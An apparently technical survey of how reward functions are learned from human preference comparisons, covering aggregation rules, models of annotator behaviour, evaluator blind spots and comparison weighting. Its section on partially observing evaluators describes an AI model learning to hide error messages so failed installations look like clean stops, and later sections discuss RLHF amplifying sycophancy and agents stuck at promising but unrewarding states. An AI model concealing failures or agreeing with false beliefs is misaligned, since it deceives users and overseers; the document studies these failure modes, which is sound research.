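Losing average utility is a failure only if average utility is the right target, and critics object that it lets people with extreme preferences dominate. In the 50% win-rate population above, average utility favours an option that 97.5% of people consider worse than every alternative, because the other 2.5% want it a hundred times as intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". To these critics, a Borda score has a safeguard because it limits each person's influence. Defenders of average utility can answer with the Pell Grant example, where the minority feels strongly because it has much more at stake.

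Averaging utilities also requires a common unit across people. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If two people have the same amount at stake but one answers more consistently, a model fitted to each person separately will assign larger utilities to the more consistent person, who then has more influence on the average. People who understand how the average works can also gain influence by exaggerating, though Borda scores can reward misreporting too.

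Other targets give priority to people who do badly. Halpern and colleagues compare an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Average utility is 2 for both. In a population of two, Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, is 4 for the equal option and 3 for the unequal one. The max-min rule, which maximises the utility of the worst-off person, also favours the equal option, because that person gets 2 instead of 1.

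Shirali and colleagues point out that both rules depend on information that comparisons don't provide. Comparisons reveal only differences in a person's utility, so adding 10 to the second person's utility for every option would leave all the comparisons unchanged. But the products would become 2 × 12 = 24 for the equal option and 3 × 11 = 33 for the unequal one, which reverses the ranking. The max-min ranking reverses as well. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and they choose equal weights as the natural default. The proof concerns what comparisons can measure and does not show that weighted sums are fairer. Developers who want to protect the worst-off would need data that fix a common zero point, such as ratings against an agreed standard.

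*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats average utility as one of several objectives, including ones that limit harm or remove the incentive to misreport. Shirali and colleagues likewise call the choice of rule a social and policy question. They accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people, and that in some settings people may not have anything like a reward function. For those cases, they suggest defining the objective in terms of choice probabilities, as the Borda score, the majority winner and the maximal lottery already do.

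## Choose the feedback and a model of how people give it

Even one person's answers can fit several reward functions, because what an answer reveals depends on how the person reached it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same either way, so a developer who assumes the wrong model of her behaviour can learn the wrong goal.

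### Two ways to judge a stretch of behaviour

Annotators often compare segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as a few seconds of a robot's movement. The standard model extends Bradley-Terry by adding up the rewards in each segment:

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ( Σ r over segment 1 − Σ r over segment 2 ).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Let V(s) be the highest total reward one can expect from state s onwards, and let Q(s, a) be the expected total after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal advantage of an action is

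A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. A segment's regret is the sum of −A over its steps, and the regret model is

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ( regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1 ).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. The rewards in each segment sum to −2, so the first model predicts that people choose each segment equally often. But the first segment leaves the robot three steps from the goal and the second leaves it seven steps away, so their regrets are 0 and 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

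The models can also favour opposite segments. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The sum-of-rewards model favours the first car because only the second has lost any reward so far, whereas the regret model favours the second. The models also differ when an outcome depends on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket leads to a high sum of rewards, but it was still a poor decision.

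Knox and colleagues tested both models on 50 people recruited online, who compared segments of a van driving around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. The researchers taught participants these values first, so both models' predictions could be computed from the true reward function. The regret model fit people's answers better than the sum-of-rewards model, but neither predicted individual answers well. Over 1,812 preferences, the average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model and 0.69 for guessing, which means they gave people's actual answers typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%.

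With about 180 preferences or more, the policies learned with both models always drove near-optimally. With fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the sum-of-rewards model. Without those comparisons, that model did worse than random driving.

### When the learned reward is really an advantage

Most developers fit the sum-of-rewards model. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what they get if people actually answer according to regret. Since regret is the negative sum of advantages, the true choice probability is

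σ( Σ A over segment 1 − Σ A over segment 2 ),

while the fitted probability is

σ( Σ r̂ over segment 1 − Σ r̂ over segment 2 ),

where r̂ is the learned reward function. The two formulas have the same form, so setting r̂ = A reproduces every choice probability exactly, and no other function can fit better. If each segment is a single step and every pair appears in the data, the fit converges to A plus an unknown constant c, since comparisons of equally long segments leave the level of the rewards open. In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step, but with c = 0 the learned function gives 0 to a step towards the goal and −2 to a step away.

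When c = 0, this mistake doesn't change the optimal policy. No action has a positive advantage, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and a policy earns 0 only by always taking a best action. Using the advantage as a reward is potential shaping with Φ = V. It can speed up training, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. In simulations on 100 small grid worlds, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward.

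The constant causes trouble when a policy can influence how long a task lasts. If c = 1.5, the reward is +1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. A robot can then gain a total reward of 1 per round trip by moving back and forth forever, so it never has a reason to arrive. Knox and colleagues predicted that a policy would avoid ending the task if some loop had a positive total reward, and would seek to end it if every loop had a negative total. In 1,080 training runs, this rule was highly predictive of whether the mistake helped or hurt.

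One remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for every further step. This pushes the best learned value in each state towards 0 and greatly improved performance in 30 grid worlds, though it did not remove the bias completely. Anyone confident in the regret model can use a simpler remedy, which is to skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, since adding the same constant to every advantage does not change which action is highest.

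Knox and colleagues argue that developers of chatbots already do something equivalent. Their reward models score one response at a time, and training maximises each score as though the conversation ended there. If the scores are rewards, this training ignores how a response affects later turns. If annotators take those effects into account, the scores estimate advantages, and maximising them one at a time is correct. The second interpretation would help explain why the method works well, but the experiments used simulated answers in grid worlds and did not test how chatbot annotators judge responses.

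### When the learned reward is really long-run value

A close relative of this mistake can be far more damaging. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares two steps from the same state s, one leading to x and the other to y. If the person looks ahead, the log odds of choosing the first are

[r(s) + V(x)] − [r(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y).

A developer who assumes that only rewards within the segments matter, and who attaches rewards to states, fits

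[r̂(s) + r̂(x)] − [r̂(s) + r̂(y)] = r̂(x) − r̂(y).

If the comparisons link all the states, the fit converges to V plus a constant. The learned function then gives high reward to promising states, whether or not good outcomes follow.

Their main example has three states. A common state gives a reward of 0, a stepping stone costs 1, and a goal gives a large reward M. From the common state, an attempt to move on reaches the stepping stone with a small probability ε. The next move reaches the goal, and the one after that returns to the common state. A policy can also stay at the stepping stone indefinitely. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the average payoffs per step are as follows, with the value of the common state set to 0:

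| Function used as the reward | Stay at the stepping stone | Keep cycling through the goal |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | +0.97 |
| Long-run value | +97.1 | +1.92 |
| Optimal advantage | −1.97 | 0 |

Training on value thus produces the worst possible policy. Training on the advantage avoids this because the advantage subtracts the value of the current state and so rewards only progress. In this example, even a reward function made of 97% true reward and 3% value favours staying put.

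According to Marklund and colleagues, the example depends on the policy being unable to visit highly rewarding states often and being able to remain in a state that is promising but unrewarding. They cite a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps a patient practising short periods of restraint and never moves on to a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming.

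One remedy, described in Van Roy's December 2025 lecture notes (*Reward Learning*), is to model each choice as depending on the rewards in a segment plus the value of its final state, and to learn both the reward and value functions from the data. This requires sufficiently varied comparisons. If they only show single steps from a shared state, r(s) cancels as above and the answers give no direct information about the reward.

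### Options the person never considered

A choice is also evidence about the options a person rejected, so a learner needs to know what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

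They assume Boltzmann rationality, so a person picks option c from a set C with probability

P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)), summing over every c′ in C.

A wrong assumption about C affects the inference through the sum in the denominator. Suppose a person dislikes lava but can only take routes that cross three or four squares of it, and chooses three. The learner starts out thinking it equally likely that every square of lava is worth −1 to the person or that every square is worth +1. With β = 1 and the correct set of options, the choice favours dislike by 2.7 to 1. But if the learner assumes the options were routes with zero, one, two or three squares of lava, the person appears to have chosen the worst one, and the choice favours liking by 20 to 1. After ten such choices the odds are about 10 trillion to 1, so more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong hypothesis.

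Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of error in four grid worlds, with 24 runs for each kind. They measured the loss in true reward compared with a learner that knew the real options.

| Relation between the real and assumed options | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sets overlap, and the best option is in both | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| Assumed set contains all the real options and a better one | 0.228 | 1.64 |
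| Sets overlap, but the best option is only in the assumed set | 2.059 | 24.73 |

The median loss was 0 for every kind of error, so the averages reflect a few very bad cases. The last row is the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, because a set that includes every real option always contains something worse than the person's choice, provided the person had a real choice to make. But they drew most of the sets at random, so the frequencies are weak evidence about the mistakes people and robots actually make.

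Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the annotator sees both options. This is a reason to prefer them to feedback that leaves the alternatives unstated, though the annotator still may not see everything that matters about each option.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who judge an AI system by an incomplete record of its actions. In their model, evaluators form a belief about what happened and compare the total rewards they expect under that belief. If the same actions always leave the same record, standard RLHF converges to a function that scores each course of action by how good its record makes it look.

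One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software and leaves a log for the user. Compared with stopping before the main installation, a visible failure is worth −5. Hiding the error message makes a failure worse for the user, at −(5 + h) for some extra cost h, but leaves the same log as stopping early. If the evaluator sees that log and thinks there is a probability p that it hides a failure, it looks worth −p·(5 + h). Hiding the error therefore pays whenever

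p < 5 / (5 + h).

With h = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a cover-up to discourage it. An evaluator who is 20% sure gives a hidden failure a score of −1.2 and a visible one −5, although the hidden failure is actually worth −6.

The assistant may also have the opposite problem and produce long logs that the user doesn't want, because evaluators would not recognise a success without them. Lang and colleagues prove that when standard RLHF produces a suboptimal policy in this setting, then compared with the best policy, it must lead evaluators to overestimate it more, give up true reward to make them underestimate it less, or both.

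Developers who know the evaluator's beliefs can build them into the behaviour model. This recovers the right policy in the example with long logs but fails in the installation example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The learner can infer only a weighted average of those two outcomes' rewards from the evaluator's answers. If the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the messages were off, adding 4 to the reward for that outcome and subtracting 1 from the other changes no answer, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. A learner could therefore conclude from perfect data that switching off error messages is desirable. These results are theoretical, and they assume that evaluators otherwise choose sensibly, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic.

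### Differences that nobody noticed

Even a complete record is no use if the evaluator misses the important part. A subtle factual error in a fluent answer may be on the screen without affecting the choice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of choosing a over b as

ℓ(a, b) = η(a, b) + β(a, b) · [v(a) − v(b)].

Here v is the value the person would assign after careful thought, and β measures how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. β is like the reliability parameter in Boltzmann rationality, except that it can vary between pairs. The default η represents influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the first answer displayed.

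The labels determine only the total, ℓ. Very different explanations can therefore produce the same choices:

| Share choosing a | Default η | Attention β | Value gap v(a) − v(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 73% | 0 | 0.1 | +10 |
| 73% | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +10 |

A Bradley-Terry fit treats an even split as evidence that two answers are equally good. But one answer could be much better for a reason the person missed, as the last row shows.

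Xing's proof that unlimited labels cannot resolve this is short. Take the true log odds for every pair. Choose any values v and any non-negative attention levels β, then set

η(a, b) = ℓ(a, b) − β(a, b) · [v(a) − v(b)].

Substituting this into the model gives back the observed log odds, so every set of values fits the data perfectly. Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because any values that put each pair in the order most choices favour still fit, with β(a, b) = ℓ(a, b) / [v(a) − v(b)]. A larger reward model or a different estimator cannot recover the size of any gap between values, because the labels do not contain that information.

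Better data collection can remove some of the ambiguity. If the only default is a preference for the first answer, showing each pair in both orders reverses the sign of η, so averaging the two log odds cancels it. Low attention is harder to fix. Even if β is known and there is no default, the number of labels needed to tell which option is better grows at least in proportion to 1/β² when β is small. An annotator with a tenth of the attention would have to supply about a hundred times as many labels.

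Response times can indicate how far apart two options are, which choices alone may barely reveal. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap in closeness on every trial. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. For a given gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar also went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, though people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

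This supports recording response times, but at 0.035 bits per trial, gaining one bit would take at least 29 trials. The experiment also did not test the hardest case, where differences are easy to miss, because all its differences were visible on the screen. An annotator who misses an error in a long answer may hesitate as long as one facing a real tie, or may answer quickly and confidently.

### Whether there is a stable preference to measure

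All these models assume that a person's answers reflect a fixed set of values. Psychologists have long had reasons to doubt this. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic documented preference reversals, in which people choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher value on a numerical scale. For such a person, averaging ratings and fitting a model to choices would rank the two options in opposite orders.

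Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect a settled preference. People sometimes answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The researchers looked in PRISM for pairs of ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

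They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They compared 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

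Random inconsistency averages out, but if a person's ratings change systematically with the wording, what the estimator converges to depends on which wordings the developers used. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of a systematic pattern in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

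Defenders of current practice can reply that unstable answers still contain information. Someone who picks a over b in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for a, and a model with extra terms for annotators and questions could represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that shift with legitimate considerations, but they object to treating a reaction to wording, or an answer given without any opinion, as a weak preference. They expect preferences to be stable in the many annotation tasks that involve clear differences in quality. The problem is most serious for contested questions about values, and asking some of those questions twice, in different words, takes fairly little extra work and can reveal unstable answers.

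### Training people to fit the model

Developers can try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways. The first gives people the information they need to apply a chosen model. This requires knowing the true reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. The second trains people to follow the model. The third changes the question they answer. This increased conformity with both the sum-of-rewards and regret models, but the increase was significant only for particular models in particular settings.

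If people can learn either model, there is a case for teaching them the regret model. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model always determine the set of optimal policies, whereas comparisons generated by the sum-of-rewards model may not. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Someone who compares sums of rewards without error prefers winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing. They would give the same answers if the prize were 9, even though the safe action would then be the better choice. Someone who compares regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and the safe action when the prize is 9.

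Judging by regret requires more knowledge, however, because people have to know which action was best. If they are wrong about how the world works, their mistakes become part of the learned goal. Teaching people to judge decisions instead of outcomes makes their answers easier to interpret, but it does not give them information they lack. An evaluator who applies the regret model perfectly to the installation log will still favour the hidden error if the log makes it look as though the assistant simply stopped.

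## Choose which comparisons to collect

Annotators can compare only a small share of the possible pairs of responses, so developers must choose which pairs to show and how often. This choice affects only the precision of the learned scores if the Bradley-Terry model is right, but it also helps determine which reward function the fit converges to if the model is wrong.

### Precision when the model is right

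How often each pair is compared affects the sampling error, even when it doesn't change the scores the method converges to. Suppose three options A, B and C are about equally good and developers can collect 3,000 comparisons. If they divide them evenly among the three pairs, the standard error of each score difference is about 0.052. If they collect 2,800 on A against B and 100 on each other pair, the standard error falls to 0.037 for A against B and rises to 0.143 for the other two pairs. With more data, both designs converge to the same scores.

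### The cycle condition

Write ℓ(a, b) for the log odds that people choose a over b. In the Bradley-Terry model this equals r(a) − r(b), so the scores cancel around any loop of comparisons:

ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c) + ℓ(c, a) = 0.

The same holds for longer loops. Xing also proves the converse. If the compared pairs link all the options and the log odds sum to zero around every loop, a single reward function reproduces all the log odds, and it is unique up to an added constant. One option is given a score of 0, and each other option's score is the sum of the log odds along any path from it to that option. All paths give the same score because every loop sums to zero.

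Preferences can break this condition without being circular. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but the log odds around the loop sum to about 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two win rates imply that A beats C about 92% of the time. As Fang and colleagues note, Bradley-Terry probabilities always satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates.

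The condition does not constrain data without loops. If annotators compare every response only with a default, some reward function always fits perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the reward is the intended one. Xing points out that a consistent bias, such as a fixed bonus for familiar formats, meets the condition and becomes part of the learned reward.

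### The weighted projection

When the loops don't sum to zero, the limit has a simple approximate form. Xing shows that if all the log odds are small, it is close to the reward function that minimises

Σ w(a, b) · [ℓ(a, b) − (r(a) − r(b))]²,

where w(a, b) is the comparison weight. This is a weighted least-squares fit to the log odds. It follows from the Kullback-Leibler projection described earlier, because near 50% the divergence for one pair is about an eighth of the squared error in its log odds. The solution is

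r ≈ (BᵀWB)⁺ BᵀWℓ.

Here ℓ lists the log odds of the compared pairs. B has a row for each pair and a column for each option, with +1 for the first option in the pair, −1 for the second and 0 elsewhere, so Br lists the score differences. W is a diagonal matrix of the comparison weights. The product BᵀWℓ gives each option the weighted total of its log odds against its opponents, and (BᵀWB)⁺ turns these totals into scores by adjusting for the opponents' strength. The symbol ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse, which is needed because adding a constant to every score leaves the score differences unchanged. It selects the solution whose scores average zero. If no log odds exceed ε in size, the approximation error is of order ε³.

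### How correct majorities can produce the wrong ranking

Xing gives an example in which people would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0 if they judged carefully. The log odds in the data are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. This can happen when people notice the difference between B and C more easily than the other two. In every pair, the majority still prefers the better option.

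Set C's score to 0 and weight the pairs equally. Setting the derivatives of the weighted sum to zero gives

2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε,

so r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3. The fit ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B. B's large margin over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. B also has the highest Borda score, which a Bradley-Terry fit follows when the pairs have equal weights. Xing confirms that the reversal persists in the exact fit at ε = 0.4, where the win rates are those in the example with 60% and 88% above.

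Collecting the pairs in different proportions can restore the correct order. The following extension is not part of Xing's paper and holds for small ε. Let w be the share of comparisons between A and B, and let each other pair have a share v = (1 − w)/2. Writing x for A's score and y for B's, the fit minimises

w(ε − x + y)² + v(ε − x)² + v(5ε − y)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

w(ε − x + y) + v(ε − x) = 0,

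−w(ε − x + y) + v(5ε − y) = 0.

Adding the equations gives x + y = 6ε. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2w(ε − x + y) = v(4ε + x − y), and substituting for v gives

x − y = (8w − 4)ε / (3w + 1).

A therefore returns to first place once comparisons of A with B make up more than half of the data.

| Share of comparisons between A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
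| One third | 2.67ε | 3.33ε | 0 |
| One half | 3ε | 3ε | 0 |
| 80% | 3.35ε | 2.65ε | 0 |

The threshold changes when the log odds are larger. At ε = 0.4, the same calculation with the exact logistic curve gives a threshold of about 42%.

Leaving out a pair has an even stronger effect. If developers collect only A against B and B against C, the scores are 6ε, 5ε and 0, and A comes first. If they collect only A against C and B against C, the scores are ε, 5ε and 0, and B comes first by 4ε. Each reward function fits its own data perfectly because neither dataset contains a loop.

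### How inconsistent real comparisons are

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Every reward function leaves at least 4.2% of the variation in the log odds (measured as a weighted sum of squares) unexplained. To see how much sampling noise alone would leave unexplained, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the best Bradley-Terry fit. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% across these datasets and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty.

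The votes are therefore unlikely to come from a single set of scores, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The evidence also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). With a misfit this small, the choice of weights would matter mainly for models with nearly equal scores. However, the votes pool many prompts and voters, so they cannot show how inconsistent the comparisons are for a single prompt, where a chatbot's reward model has to compare responses.

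### A reversed reward gap

Large inconsistencies can change which kind of behaviour training encourages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When RLHF changes the policy only slightly, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the difference in average reward equals the average log odds of choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one, so developers could predict the effect of training directly from the comparisons.

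Their counterexample shows that the prediction can fail when the model is wrong. Responses a and b agree with the user's mistake, while c and d correct it. The base model produces a 10% of the time, b 50%, c 30% and d 10%, and data collectors sample pairs in those proportions. Response b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94.4% of the time and c beats b 64.4% of the time, so the log odds around this loop sum to about 7.3. Response a beats b 49.1% of the time, c 41.4% and d 12.6%.

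The average log odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the fitted average reward favours correction by 0.066. The average log odds are positive only because of b's win over d, which contributes +0.81, while the other three pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response together contribute −0.49. That win affects the fit much less, because its pair is uncommon and the fitted rewards must also account for the rest of the loop.

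Weighting all six pairs equally reverses the sign again. The fitted gap, still averaged over the base model's responses, becomes about +0.30 in favour of agreement. This recalculation is not in the paper, but it uses the same win rates, so the change comes only from the weights.

Shapira and colleagues also give a condition under which the sign is safe. Let e be the average error in the fitted win rates for pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response, and suppose the true and fitted win rates for these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ. A positive average in the log odds then guarantees a positive reward gap if it exceeds

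e / (δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.2 and an average error of two percentage points, a log-odds average above 0.125 is enough. In the counterexample, δ is 0.02 and the average error is about 17 points, so the threshold is about 8.8. The researchers constructed these win rates to show that a reversal is possible, and the example doesn't show how common reversals are.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

The set of responses also affects the weights. A paraphrase of an existing response adds pairs to the data but almost no new information about people's preferences. Social choice theorists call a voting rule independent of clones if adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. The Borda score lacks this property. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard reward fit lacks it too, and that even a near-duplicate can change the scores substantially.

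In the 60/40 population described earlier, A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. B has the highest Borda score, 0.7 against 0.6 for A. If we add three paraphrases of B, and people choose at random between versions of B, then B's average falls to (0.4 + 1 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.58. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, so a fit to uniformly sampled pairs now ranks A first. The majority winner is A in both cases, since the copies don't change any existing win rate.

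Procaccia and colleagues propose giving each response x a weight u(x), which is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to x than to any other response in the data. They measure closeness between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Their estimator maximises

Σ u(x)·u(y)·P(x ≻ y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

minus a similarly weighted penalty on large scores. It ranks responses by a weighted average win rate. If A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, the copies of B have to share B's third. The weighted averages remain 0.633 for B and 0.567 for A, counting a response's comparison with itself or a copy as half a win.

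If every annotator's values change gradually with the distance between responses, adding a sufficiently close copy of a response provably barely changes the scores. This protects against accidental duplication and against someone flooding the data with near-copies. It also lets developers add responses without checking for duplicates first.

The researchers illustrated this by having the language model GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit but barely changed the averages under the weighted fit. Because the researchers simulated the annotators and chose the case to show the problem, the result can't be used to estimate how often duplicates distort real reward models.

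The correction requires developers to choose an embedding and define the space of possible responses, and both choices affect the weights. An unusual response in an empty part of the space can receive a large weight even if no user would ever see it. Texts that are close in the embedding may also differ greatly in value, as "take two tablets" and "take twenty tablets" do. The theory also assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, but in practice a response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first, which adds another choice.

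### Queries with more than two options

Near-duplicates cause a different problem when annotators choose from more than two options. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^r. This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.

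*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is implausible for language. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and cat lovers are equally likely to choose "cat" or "feline". When people are offered "dog", "cat" and "feline", the shares should be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. But a model with IIA that gives "dog" and "cat" equal shares when they are the only options must keep those shares equal when "feline" is added. Since "feline" is as popular as "cat", each option then gets 1/3.

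The error can make a reward model favour what most people reject. Suppose 60% of people want message type A, 40% want type B, and every list contains two A messages and one B message. The majority splits evenly between the A messages, so each gets 30% of the choices and the B message gets 40%. The fitted model then gives B a reward log(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than A's. If the same people compare one message of each type, the learned preference reverses and B's reward is log(3/2), or about 0.41, lower than A's.

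Xu and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose each list contains k messages drawn from a base model, which writes the first kind with probability z. With unlimited data, a policy trained on the fitted reward moves entirely to the second kind if the share of people who want the first is below

(z − z^k) / (1 − z^k − (1 − z)^k).

For k = 2, this threshold is always 1/2, so the majority gets what it wants. For k = 3, it simplifies to (1 + z)/3. For k = 4 and z = 0.8, it is about 66%, so a 60% majority loses. The more often the base model already writes what most people want, the larger the majority has to be. DPO fails under the same condition.

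The researchers found the same effect with answers to questions such as whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Each list contained one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred the GPT-4 answers, the learned reward could favour the GPT-3.5 answer. If people who prefer GPT-4 choose among its three answers at random, this happens whenever they make up less than three quarters of the annotators.

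Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is not pronounced in standard RLHF with pairs. That is a good reason to keep using pairs, or to avoid listing several versions of the same answer. But pairs are not always enough. Inclusive learning, a method meant to reflect the range of people's preferences, treats a message's probability as its reward. If preferences split 60/40 between two kinds of message, it trains the model to make each message of the first kind 1.5 times as likely as each message of the second. With 10 possible messages of the first kind and 100 of the second, the first kind gets only 13% of the probability, before any penalty for moving away from the base model.

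### Uniform, expected-use or importance weights

Equal weights are simple and easy to report, and they connect the fit to the Borda score. But they are only as neutral as the list of options, since adding paraphrases or weak alternatives shifts weight toward comparisons that involve them. Equal weights also give the same influence to choices that users never face and choices that the system makes constantly.

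Weighting by expected use addresses this by sampling pairs from the prompts the system is likely to receive and the responses it is likely to produce. The fit is then most accurate for the cases the system is likely to face most often. This sampling also reduces the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, which, as described earlier, can greatly reduce the average utility RLHF achieves. However, training changes the policy, so its later responses may differ from those used to set the weights. Rare choices also get little weight, even when a mistake would be serious.

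Importance weights give more influence to pairs where choosing wrongly would do more harm. In Xing's example, developers who care most about choosing between A and B could give that pair over half the weight, but the fit would then be less accurate for B over C. If the A–B pair gets 80% of the weight, the fitted log odds of B over C are 2.65ε, compared with 3.33ε under equal weights and a true value of 5ε. Developers also need to state and defend their choice of importance weights, because it is a value judgement that cannot be inferred from the comparisons.

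Developers don't have to collect pairs in the same proportions as the weights they choose. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) first defines the target, then corrects for how the data were collected. One of its targets is the least-squares projection of the log odds with equal weights on all pairs, averaged over prompts. The estimator predicts win rates with a machine-learning model, then uses the observed labels to correct the predictions. It divides each correction by the probability of selecting that pair, so each label on a rarely collected pair counts for more. The sampling plan then affects only precision, as it does when the Bradley-Terry model is right.

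This makes the target stable but doesn't make it correct. The equally weighted projection still ranks B first in Xing's example. In simulations, the projection estimator was more accurate than one that assumed the Bradley-Terry model when that model failed, but less accurate when it held.

Once developers have fixed the target, they can choose pairs to reduce uncertainty. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule that samples a pair more often if people disagree about it, if its win rate strongly affects the target, or if labels for it are cheap. In their simulation, the rule slightly reduced the average squared error, from 0.0297 to 0.0286 for Bradley-Terry scores and from 0.00141 to 0.00130 for Borda scores, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Using such a rule without the correction is risky because an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the resulting data would give extra weight to contested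 pairs and could converge to a different reward function.

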